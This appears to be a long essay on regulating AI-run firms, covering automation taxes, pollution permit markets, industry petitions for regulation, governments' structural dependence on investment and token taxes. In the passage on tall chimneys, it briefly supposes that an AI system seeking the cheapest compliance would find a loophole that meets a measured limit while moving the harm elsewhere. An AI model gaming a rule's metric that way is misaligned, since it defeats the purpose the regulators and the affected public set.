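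A tax per automated task also needs something to count. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it is hard to measure the "pay" of an AI "worker", and that a tax on bought-in AI services could encourage companies to develop their own, although those that only use AI as a tool would rarely find this worthwhile. Most of the American proposals that *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes would tax AI usage instead. For example, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on token charges, the fees for the text a model processes, with the proceeds set aside for displaced workers. If token charges were the whole cost of AI in the worked example, his surcharge would add 3p a task and reduce automation from 66.5% to 63.5%. Closing the gap would take a surcharge of 105%. A usage tax would also fall equally on AI that helps workers and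 AI that replaces them.

Finally, the model has no untaxed foreign rivals, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

### Other models, other remedies

Some economists start from different assumptions and don't recommend slowing automation. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people displaced by AI find other work at lower wages and everyone spends their income on the same final good, so firms as a group do not run short of customers. Taxing production would then only waste output. The paper instead recommends taxing the workers who build AI, whose wages rise faster than the economy grows, and paying the money to those whose wages fall. Taxes would change what firms do in this model too, but slowing AI adoption would be a mistake.

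*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which prices adjust and households save. In this model, automation can raise or lower total consumption, depending on how productive it is, whether workers can retrain and who owns the gains. Bayraktar does not claim that firms automate too much. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between higher and lower total consumption.

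The closest reply, *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), treats the layoff trap as one case of a wider model. In the model, firms sell services in a local market, and a firm that keeps its team earns more from each customer but has to pay the team's wages. In an example with invented numbers, a team brings in an extra 10p for every pound of local spending and costs an extra £8. If every firm keeps its team, local spending is £100 per firm and the team brings in £10, so keeping it is more profitable. If every firm automates, spending falls to £60 and a team would bring in only £6, so automating is more profitable. Even if wages fell and the team cost £7, no firm would rebuild its team alone.

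A firm in this market does best by doing what the others do, whereas in the layoff trap it does best by automating whatever they do. Firms' expectations of each other therefore matter, and so does the size of the government's response. A tax equal to the harm done by one more automated job may leave the town stuck where it is. Banerjee and Wang propose adding temporary support, large enough to get firms back to the point where keeping staff is profitable without it. The government could then withdraw the support but keep the tax. If the spending from payrolls is too weak to change which choice is more profitable, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's case applies again.

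All of this is theory, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present their result as a weakness in how markets work that may or may not become a crisis. According to Fortune (2026), Stanford researchers found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others since late 2022. But AI could do little in 2022, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that higher interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work may have contributed. It is also impossible to tell from job figures whether one firm's layoffs reduced another's sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits in industries with many competitors during mass layoffs, since cheaper production would normally raise profits. They add that layoffs would have to be larger and faster than any so far for the effect to show.

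## What rules have achieved, and why firms ask for them

The tax on automated tasks exists only in models and proposals so far, but governments have limited and priced pollution for decades, and economists have measured how firms responded. Pollution usually fell, as the leverage premise predicts, but often by less than the headline figures suggest. Some firms have even asked governments to impose rules on them and their competitors. They may have believed the premise too, or had another reason for asking.

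### A market in sulphur permits

By the late 1980s, many Americans feared that acid rain was damaging forests and lakes. Its main cause was sulphur dioxide, mostly from coal-burning power stations. Until then, pollution rules had usually required plants to install specific equipment or set one emission rate for a whole class of them. In 1990 Congress tried a market instead. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes its history. The government gave each power station a number of permits, each allowing it to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. A station that emitted less than its permits allowed could sell the rest or save them for later, and one that emitted more had to buy extra permits.

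The first phase, from 1995, covered the 263 most polluting generating units. From 2000 the programme covered about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel units in the continental United States, and capped their emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Nobody had credible estimates of what different caps would be worth. Officials set the cap roughly where further cuts began to look much more expensive. The cut was also large enough to win over environmentalists and keep a campaign promise by President George H. W. Bush. This is close to what Baumol and Oates had recommended, which was to choose the target politically and use a market to reach it.

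Between 1990 and 2004, the power stations' emissions fell by 36%, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, even though they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Emissions fell to the level of the cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons by 2010. Almost every station complied. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and stations were fined $2,000 for each ton without a permit. Permits sold for $273 at the government's 2004 auction, far less than the fine, so stations had no financial reason to cheat.

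Trading also saved money. Estimates of the saving range from 15% to 90% in studies that compare the programme with rules dictating how to clean up. Costs were also well below the forecasts, although politicians exaggerated the difference. Early estimates for the full cap had been only $225 to $500 a ton, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly, a trade magazine, yet the White House later claimed that the cuts had cost less than a tenth of the predicted price.

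Cheaper rail freight caused part of the fall in emissions. In 1976 and 1980 Congress freed rail companies to set their own freight rates, and by 1993 the average cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the Midwest had more than halved. Many stations switched to this coal because it was cheap, and emissions from the stations in the permit programme were already falling ten years before it began. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways and two-thirds to the permits. This split depends on an estimate of what the stations would have emitted without the permit market.

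The permits did let stations make full use of the cheaper coal. In the first phase, just over half the units complied mainly by switching to low-sulphur coal or blending it in, and they produced 59% of the reductions. Only about a tenth installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the flue gas. If Congress had required a scrubber on every chimney, stations would have had little reason to look for cleaner coal.

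The programme is an imperfect test of the leverage premise because the power companies hardly competed. In 1990, regulators set electricity prices to cover each company's costs, so a company that overlooked a cheap way to cut emissions did not lose customers to rivals. Some companies did overlook cheap options. In the first two years, the cost of removing one more ton of emissions varied widely from plant to plant, so some companies were paying for cuts that others could have made for less. On Alchian's account, an industry under more competitive pressure should respond better. Oil refiners did compete, and in the 1980s they traded rights to add lead to petrol. Leaded petrol disappeared faster than the government had expected, and trading saved about $250 million a year.

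The permits changed what power stations did, but they helped lakes and forests less than Congress had hoped, because these recover from acid much more slowly than scientists had thought. Most of the benefit was to people's health, which Congress had not been aiming at. Sulphur dioxide forms harmful fine particles, and evidence of the harm accumulated during the 1990s. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, over 95% of them from better health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

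This was a strong case for a lower cap, but the 1990 law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency change it. The agency tried to tighten the limits through a separate rule in 2005. When a court struck that rule down three years later, the price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 in a day. Replacement rules restricted trading between states, and by 2012 a permit cost 56 cents. Political support also weakened despite the programme's record. The 1990 amendments had passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11. In 2009 a similar plan for carbon dioxide passed the House of Representatives by only 219 to 212, and the Senate gave up on it the next year, after opponents renamed it "cap-and-tax".

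### What carbon prices have changed

Carbon dioxide is a better test in one respect, because researchers can compare firms that pay for their emissions with firms that don't. More than 70 carbon taxes and permit markets now exist. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, screened over 16,000 articles and found 80 that measured the effect of introducing a carbon price, covering 21 schemes. Most compare how emissions changed after the price was introduced in places or firms that pay it and in similar ones that don't. If emissions fell by 12% where firms paid and by 5% where they did not, the estimated effect of the price would be a reduction of about seven percentage points.

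On average, emissions were 10.4% lower than they would have been without a carbon price. That figure is probably too high, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only the estimates with enough statistical power, the average fell to 6.8%, give or take a little over one percentage point. Nearly half the studies had flaws such as a poorly matched comparison group, but leaving those out hardly changed the average.

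Across carbon-pricing schemes, higher prices haven't led to larger cuts in emissions. This looks awkward for the leverage premise, because if prices change what firms do, higher prices should change it more. The Chinese pilot markets charged less than $8 a tonne on average and cut emissions by 13.1%, while British Columbia's tax averaged $18 and cut them by 5.4%. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that firms in China had cheaper ways to cut, that fewer other policies had already pushed them to do so, and that even a low price signalled what the government wanted. If the last suggestion is right, firms may respond to a rule before it costs them much.

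The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of price from other differences between countries. About 91% of the variation in price is between schemes and 9% within them, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when one country raises its price. The few studies of such increases find that emissions fall further. Research on ordinary fuel prices is consistent with this, finding that when fuel costs 1% more, people and firms eventually use 0.31% to 0.85% less.

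Emissions covered by the European Union's permit market have halved since 2005, according to the European Commission, but the review's estimate of the carbon price's effect is a 7.3% reduction. Both figures can be right. The 7.3% is an average over the years that researchers have studied, when the price averaged about $20, while the halving also reflects everything else that affected emissions over that time, such as the spread of solar and wind power.

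The most recent figures should be read with the same care. Agence Europe's *ETS* (2025) reports that emissions from power stations and factories in the scheme fell by 5.8% in 2024, to about 1,033 million tonnes. In 2025 they fell by only about 2%, and the Commission's total for that year fell by 1.3%. Some of the 2025 fall came from lower production. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, attributes a 5.5% drop in the country's industrial emissions largely to its weak economy. Across the EU, emissions from heavy industry fell by 2.5%, which the Commission linked partly to a slowdown in construction, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* (2026).

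European permits now cost far more than permits did in most of the schemes studied. Analysts at S&P Global (2026) expected an average of €68 to €72 a tonne for the middle of 2026, whereas fewer than ten studies in the review cover a scheme with an average price above $30. The effect may well be larger at today's prices, but researchers have so far measured only a modest response to fairly low charges. The tax that closes the gap in the layoff model would roughly double what firms pay for AI, and nobody can predict how firms would respond to that from their response to a $4 permit in Shanghai.

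### A taller chimney

Acid rain was largely the result of an earlier rule. In the 1970s, the United States limited how much sulphur dioxide the air around a power station could contain. A station could meet the limit by emitting less or by releasing the gas higher up, and building a taller chimney was often cheaper. Power companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet. The air nearby improved, but the gas drifted tens or hundreds of miles and came down as acid.

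Firms obeyed this rule, as they later obeyed the permit market, and both changed which course was most profitable. The 1970s rule made high readings near the plant expensive, so companies spent money on lowering the readings. Under the permit market, a company needs a permit for each ton of gas wherever the wind takes it, so a taller chimney doesn't reduce the number it must buy. If a legislature tested the river just below the dye works' outflow pipe, it could expect the works to build a longer pipe. An AI system told to find the cheapest way to comply would presumably find this solution sooner than a human manager would.

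Permits had a milder version of the same fault. A ton emitted upwind of a big city harms more people than a ton emitted over the sea, but each required one permit. Schmalensee and Stavins cite work suggesting that the programme would have done more good if stations had needed more permits for more harmful tons.

### Potters and weavers

Karl Marx describes in *Capital Volume One* how 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned in 1863 for a law against their own practice of employing children for long hours. They said they wanted a law because, although they deplored the evils of the trade, "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" among manufacturers. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the following year.

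The potters made Homann's argument more than a century before he did. Marx, and later Weber, concluded that the good or ill will of an individual capitalist makes little difference.

He added a more recent case from Blackburn, where mill owners agreed to shorten working hours for a time after the price of raw cotton rose. The wealthier owners, who both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. When the agreement ended in November 1871, the small owners urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to support them. Like the nine firms in the pact, they had seen others profit from their restraint, and they wanted a law that would bind the big mills too.

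Owners also cared whether a law bound everyone in practice. The Ten Hours' Act of 1847 limited the working day of women and young people, but many mills got round it by sending them in and out in relays. This kept the machines running for up to fifteen hours, and inspectors could not tell how long each person had worked. Magistrates, some of them mill owners, reached different verdicts in different districts. By 1850 some owners were complaining that mills in large towns could evade the Act while those in the country could not find enough workers to run relays. Parliament then fixed the same hours for all, between six in the morning and six in the evening.

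These owners were not typical. Most of Marx's chapter is about manufacturers who fought the Factory Acts in Parliament, in the courts and on the factory floor. The petition is good evidence that some firms saw themselves as trapped by competition, but much weaker evidence that a trapped industry will usually ask for help.

### What the AI companies asked for in 2026

Several AI companies have recently described themselves as being in the potters' position. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to stop developing a model if adequate safeguards were not in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier".

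The companies' leaders became more explicit in September. Reuters reported on the 9th that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. No company can take the other two steps alone, and those two would slow a company down most.

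*La course mondiale à l'IA défie les tentatives de régulation* ("The global AI race defies attempts at regulation"), a sceptical article in the French business magazine Alliancy, describes leaders calling for safeguards that none of them seems ready to apply alone. By its account, Amodei wants controls that depend on what a model can do as well as on how people use it, while Altman wants international standards for measuring models' capabilities. Both told the UN Security Council that voluntary promises were not enough. On 21 September, about twenty heads of state and government called for compulsory tests before a model's release. President Trump objected that an American slowdown would help China.

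In Washington, the companies got another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company can still save time and money by giving its auditor less access than its rivals give theirs. The accord may make it easier to pass a law, or it may give politicians a reason not to. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which could matter if it gains the power to compel compliance.

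Some of what the companies asked for was already law in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and corrections.

### Rules that burden rivals

Economists have also argued that a firm might ask for regulation out of self-interest. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit, for instance by keeping newcomers out. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added a second group of supporters, who have moral reasons. Baptists want the law to close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want the same law because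 they sell more whisky when the bars are shut. The Baptists supply an argument for the law that politicians can repeat in public.

Large firms can gain from a rule that costs every firm the same amount. If each dye maker has to pay £1 million a year for an audit, a firm with sales of £1 billion spends 0.1% of its sales on the audit. A firm with sales of £10 million spends 10%, which may be more than its profit. A tax on each tonne of waste has no such effect, because a small firm makes less dye and so pays less tax. Alliancy raises this worry about the AI Act, since American giants can absorb the cost of audits and paperwork more easily than a European company that is still trying to grow.

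Emissions fell under the sulphur programme, even though its rules also favoured particular firms. Congress wanted to protect producers of high-sulphur coal, so it encouraged power stations to install scrubbers early instead of switching to cleaner coal. Schmalensee and Stavins list these provisions among the possible reasons why the programme cost more than necessary. The permits were free, partly because power companies would have opposed an auction. Free permits generally favour existing firms over newcomers who have to buy theirs.

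A rule can therefore reach its goal even if its supporters are selfish, and the leverage premise does not depend on why anyone wanted the rule. But selfish support does weaken the claim that society is choosing the goals. If legislatures passed only the rules that suited the largest firms, a country would get cleaner air only when the leading power companies stood to gain from it.

### How to tell the two apart

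The size of the firms that ask for a rule is a clue to their motives. In Blackburn, small owners wanted a law to restrain large ones, which is hard to explain as a plot by big business, although the small owners certainly hoped the law would hurt their rivals. The Staffordshire petition fits either explanation. Marx describes the 26 firms' potteries as extensive, and if they employed fewer children per plate than the small workshops did, a ban would have hurt the workshops more. To tell whether Wedgwood's regret fully explains the petition, we would need to know who worked in the other potteries.

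A legislature can also test why a firm wants a rule by changing the rule's terms. It could fund the dye industry's audits with a levy on sales, so that every firm paid the same amount per tin. A firm that only wants its competitors to fit filters too should accept this, while a firm hoping to get rid of small competitors should lose interest. Exempting small firms altogether would be a poorer test, because a firm with honest motives could fairly object that exempt rivals would undercut it.

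The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which spares developers of smaller models the heaviest duties. If a leading company supports such a threshold, that is some evidence that it isn't trying to burden small rivals. But it doesn't rule that motive out, because a rival that grows will eventually cross the threshold and face costs that the leader can already afford.

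Once a rule is in force, researchers can check whether the harm went down and what happened to the rivals. The potters were probably telling the truth if children's hours fall and small potteries keep their share of the market, but probably weren't if small potteries close and the survivors work their remaining children as hard as before. Higher profits for the firms that asked for the rule would prove little on their own, and researchers would need to know whether the other firms did well too. In the layoff model, all ten firms have a selfish reason to want the tax if they get the revenue back, and none gains at another's expense.

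The AI companies' motives are unclear from this evidence. The firms asking for rules are among the largest, and they are asking for evaluations and audits, whose costs burden small competitors most. But Anthropic tied its willingness to pause to its lead over competitors, which is how a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would behave. Signing the White House accord is weak evidence either way, because it doesn't require signatories to give up anything they can't take back. The companies' response to a bill with inspectors and large fines would be better evidence, especially if they had to say publicly which clauses they wanted removed.

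The potters' petition also depended on a concern for children that an AI-run firm may lack. The potters said they wanted a law because they deplored what they were doing to children and could not afford to stop alone. A firm that pursues only profit would still ask for the tax in the layoff model, because every firm earns more under it. It might ask for a law on working hours if shorter hours cut the industry's output and pushed up prices, or if the law hurt its rivals more. But it would have no reason to ask for filters, because the fish in the river do not affect its profit. People outside the industry would have to ask for them.

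## Governments that depend on AI-run firms for revenue and investment

Suppose people outside the dye industry do ask for filters, and the government agrees to require them. No dye maker lobbies against the plan or threatens to leave. But a firm that was about to build a new factory decides that, with the extra cost, it would earn more from government bonds, and shelves the project. Builders lose contracts, tax receipts fall short, and at the next election voters blame the government for the weak economy. The new minister remembers this and takes no action on the river's pollution.

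Nobody bribed or persuaded the minister, but this story still casts doubt on the independence premise, that rule-makers can go against the firms' wishes. Political scientists call her position structural dependence. Because governments rely on private investment, investors have influence even without lobbying.

### Lindblom's prison

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of structural dependence in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and a 1982 essay, "The Market as Prison". He observed that in a market economy, businesspeople decide whether to build and hire. A government can forbid them to do things, but it can't order them to invest, so it has to give them an incentive. A rule that hurts profits therefore lowers investment and raises unemployment, and the officials who made it lose their jobs as a result. Lindblom called the market a prison because fear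 of this punishment, which nobody has to intend, stops many reforms before anyone proposes them.

A 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books distinguishes three kinds of business power in Lindblom's account. Managers decide for themselves where to put plants and which technology to use. Businesses get subsidies, tariffs and tax rebates from governments that fear poor economic performance. They also spend far more on politics than anyone else. Only the second is structural dependence. According to the review, businesses don't win every such negotiation, but governments cannot displease them too badly if they want the economy to function. Social Science Works, a German non-profit, sees the same relationship between Elon Musk and the state government of Brandenburg, where Tesla built a factory.

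If competition dictates what firms pursue, a government that lowers their returns will reliably lose investment, because a firm that keeps investing where it earns less will lose ground to competitors. An AI-run firm would probably shelve a planned factory sooner than a human manager would, and it might have no attachment to the town where the factory was to be built.

AI could, however, make governments less dependent on firms for jobs. Ministers fear factory closures mainly because people lose work. If an AI-run dye works employs twelve people, few voters will notice when it closes. The government would still lose the tax the factory paid, so it would depend on such firms more for revenue than for employment.

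Swank, in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, looked for Lindblom's mechanism in tax data from 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984. Governments tended to cut corporate taxes when business investment was low, and the cuts were larger during economic crises. Governments in economic trouble also cut personal income taxes when investment was low. Lindblom would predict these cuts, but a government trying to end a slump for its voters' sake might have made them too. The findings show that governments respond to investors, but not how much else they could have done.

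### Taxing profits without losing investment

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, built a formal model to test whether the thesis followed from its own assumptions. As they describe it, the thesis is that the system itself limits what governments can do, no matter who wins an election. In the model, owners decide how much of their profit to invest and how much to consume, and the government can tax owners and pay the money to workers.

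The key is to tax only the profits that owners take out of the firm. Suppose the owner of an AI-run firm has £100 of profit. She can spend it now, or invest it at 10% and spend the proceeds next year. The table shows how much she could spend in each case.

| Tax on profits taken out | If she takes the money out now | If she invests it and takes it out next year |
|---|---|---|
| None in either year | £100 | £110 |
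| 40% in both years | £60 | £66 |
| None this year, 40% next year | £100 | £66 |
| 40% this year, 50% next year | £60 | £55 |

With no tax, waiting a year earns her 10%. With a steady 40% tax it still earns her 10%, because the tax takes the same share of her money whenever she spends it. In general, if *r* is the return before tax, *t*₁ is this year's tax rate and *t*₂ is next year's, her return after tax is

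(1 + *r*)(1 − *t*₂)/(1 − *t*₁) − 1

When the two tax rates are equal, they cancel out, however high they are. But an ordinary profits tax with no allowance for investment would take £40 of her £100 at once and then 40% of whatever she earned on the remaining £60, which would cut her return to 6%.

Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that the thesis is false in what they call a static sense. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment. But they found that governments may still be dependent in a dynamic sense, because investment falls while owners expect a tax that has not yet taken effect. In the table, a tax due to start next year turns a 10% gain into a 34% loss. Even an expected rise in the tax rate from 40% to about 45.5% would wipe out the owner's return. Once the higher rate is in force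 and the owner expects it to last, investing earns 10% again.

Because democracies announce their plans, a party that campaigns for two years on a higher tax gives owners two years to take their money out. Voters may then see the slump before they see any benefit from the tax. A government could avoid this by raising the tax without warning, but investors would then expect it to do so again. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995) reached a similar result for capital that can move abroad, which a later section discusses. Stable taxes on uninvested profits still left investment unchanged, and mobility constrained governments more only when investors expected taxes to rise.

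Norway's tax on oil companies is close to the tax in the model. The companies pay a marginal rate of 78% on their profits, and since 2022 they have been able to deduct investments immediately when calculating the part of the tax that applies only to them. They continue to drill there, but oil fields cannot move, and companies trust Norway not to change the rules often.

A government could tax the profits of AI-run firms heavily without stopping them from investing if it set a rate early and kept to it. It would have to wait for the revenue, since a firm that invests everything it earns would pay nothing for years. The worst approach would be to delay discussing the tax until AI profits are large, because owners would then have the most to gain from taking their money out before it took effect.

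The result is more useful to a government that wants to redistribute money than to one that wants to clean up a river. A steady tax on uninvested profits leaves the return on a new dye works at 10%. A rule requiring a filter raises the cost of making dye, and if customers won't pay more, the return might drop to 7% for as long as the rule lasts. The government could use the tax on profits to fund a subsidy that makes up the difference. That would clean the river and keep investment up, but the government would be paying polluters to stop polluting.

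### When revenue no longer comes from work

Governments need citizens as well as firms, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that no longer needs its citizens will have less reason to serve them. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government in Europe to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, has less need to bargain with its citizens and can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Every state could end up in this position if most tax revenue came from the profits of AI systems.

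The United States is a long way from depending on AI-run firms for revenue. In fiscal year 2025, individual income tax brought in about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third, while corporate income tax brought in less than a tenth. Individual income tax includes tax on dividends and capital gains, but most of it still comes from pay.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show how this could change. The most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of national income, is

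(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly the taxable amount of work responds to tax. Workers currently receive about 60% of national income in the United States. If ε is 0.5, a figure chosen here only for illustration, taxes on work could raise at most 46% of national income. If workers' share fell to 10%, the ceiling would be 9.5%, well below what any rich country's government spends. The state would have to find most of its money elsewhere, whether or not it wanted to stop depending on its citizens.

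### What oil has done to politics

The comparison with oil states matters because researchers can test it. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries relying more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for differences such as income, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending dampen demands for democracy. He also found signs that oil money pays for repression, and that growth based on oil doesn't bring the education and new kinds of work that often come before democracy.

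In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark can't show the effect of the oil. They instead followed 168 countries over time, with data from as early as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general the countries did not, and some of their estimates suggested that resources had helped democracy.

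Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that treating the long history as a single period had obscured a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil differ before and after nationalisation, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil had made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies in the later period. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross had reported that oil states in that later period were 50% more likely than other states to be under autocratic rule.

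This reply helps the rentier argument, since the government's revenue should be what matters, and oil is worth little to a ruler if a foreign company takes the profit. But it also narrows the argument, because most of the evidence concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, while the fear about AI is that democracies will stop listening to their citizens. In a 2016 study, Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei compared how autocracies and democracies respond to changes in the price of their main commodity. Windfalls made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic but had no effect on democracies.

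Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. It had strong parties, courts and tax offices before companies found oil there in 1969. The state now puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad, and a guideline calls for the government to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, which is the fund's expected real return. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages, so the government has never relied on oil revenue alone.

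These studies of oil can't settle the question about AI, though, because every democracy in them still needed its people to work. A five-year price boom is weak evidence about what would happen if human work were permanently unnecessary. The studies give some reason to think that established democracies can handle a large income their citizens did not earn, and more reason to expect that AI revenue would help dictatorships last longer.

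The oil states also show that a government can be generous without being accountable. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on public jobs, health care and cheap fuel. Their citizens mostly live well enough, so Irwin and colleagues are wrong to write that most people in these two countries, as in Venezuela, live in abject poverty. But Saudis and Omanis can't vote their governments out. People in a rich AI economy might likewise receive a good income and have no say over the river.

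### Is it taxes that give people leverage?

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He mentions a remark by Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president in 2012, about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could vote like everyone else, and Romney's dismissal of them hurt his campaign.

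Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people already have little influence, and that what they have comes from their ability to vote, strike, rebel or stop working if governments push them too far. The system has to keep them around because it depends on their work, and he expects this leverage to disappear once AI can do that work. If he is right, a government could keep taxing its citizens and still have no reason to listen to them. For example, if AI funded a basic income that was then partly taxed back, millions of people would pay taxes without having anything the government needed.

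The small Gulf states complicate his view. Citizens make up about a tenth of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and foreigners do most of the work. These countries would stop functioning without the foreigners, who still have no political rights and receive few of the benefits citizens get. Employers can replace them one at a time, and the state can deport those who cause trouble. So being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work together and nobody else can easily replace them.

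Pensioners are a harder case for Mowshowitz. Most have stopped working and would make poor rebels, but politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This seems to be largely because pensioners vote. He could reply that pensioners have working children, and that workers protect pensions because they expect to draw one.

### Dependence and capture in 2026

Governments already depend on AI investment to some extent. According to a 2026 White House report cited by Irwin and colleagues, AI investment boosted American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Such figures can exaggerate the dependence, because much of the money is spent on imported chips, and those purchases add nothing to domestic production. Even so, an administration that slowed AI investment before an election would risk weaker growth.

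Some states have accepted that risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* reports that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, so on Lindblom's account it should have been among the last places to tax them. But companies can't easily move existing data centres, and residents had a grievance because data centres can push up household electricity bills. Companies can still build new data centres elsewhere, and how much investment Virginia loses to the tax will become clear over the next few years.

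Structural dependence is different from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A dependent minister still wants the filters but can't afford to lose the investment, whereas a captured minister no longer wants them, perhaps because she hopes for a job in the industry or hears only from its experts. New York hardly changed its number of taxi licences between 1937 and the 1990s, which kept the licences valuable for their owners. Capture explains this better than dependence, because the city's economy could have withstood a dispute with the taxi trade. Banning donations and restricting job moves between ministries and companies would help against capture, but the dye firm in the opening example would still have shelved its new works.

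AI companies and their backers also spend money directly on politics, which was Lindblom's third kind of power. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. This money supports opposing sides, so it doesn't show one industry capturing one government, but it may still mean that candidates on both sides need an AI company's money.

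In California, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly backed two measures that rely on outside checks. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would register with the state and meet standards of conduct. Like the potters' petition, the companies' support fits both honest and selfish motives, so it is weak evidence of capture. The risk is that if developers choose among private bodies and pay their fees, a strict certifier will lose customers to a lenient one. The selection premise will then apply to the people who are supposed to enforce the rules. The state could avoid this by assigning certifiers to developers.

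### Would token taxes or public shares help?

If AI shrinks tax revenue from wages, governments will need a replacement, and each proposal changes whom they depend on. Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax, much like the surcharge Gabriel Weinberg suggested. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report it to the tax office. The tax would go to the country where people use the model, so countries without AI companies of their own could collect it too.

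Their version taxes only AI services sold to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so it would collect nothing from a dye works that used AI to run its vats. It is also close to a sales tax, and in a country where most people lived on a state income, the government would partly be taxing its own payments. Extending it to businesses would raise more money, but the state's income would then rise with the amount of AI that firms use, and a finance minister would have a reason to oppose any rule that reduced that use, just as governments that tax gambling have a reason to oppose limits on it.

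Mowshowitz supports trying a tax on AI revenue but wonders how anyone would define it once people do most of their work under AI direction. A few large AI-run firms might be easier to tax than thousands of small ones. *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation* (Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues, 2023) found that effective tax rates on capital had risen in developing countries since the mid-1990s, partly because trade moved production into large corporations, where capital is easier to tax. But a government that gets most of its money from a few firms has more to fear from each of them.

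Governments could also own part of the firms. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Sam Altman has proposed an American Equity Fund to share the gains from owning AI. By Przeworski and Wallerstein's reasoning, a tax that was never repeated would not reduce the return on later investment, but it might while Congress was debating it or if investors expected a second one.

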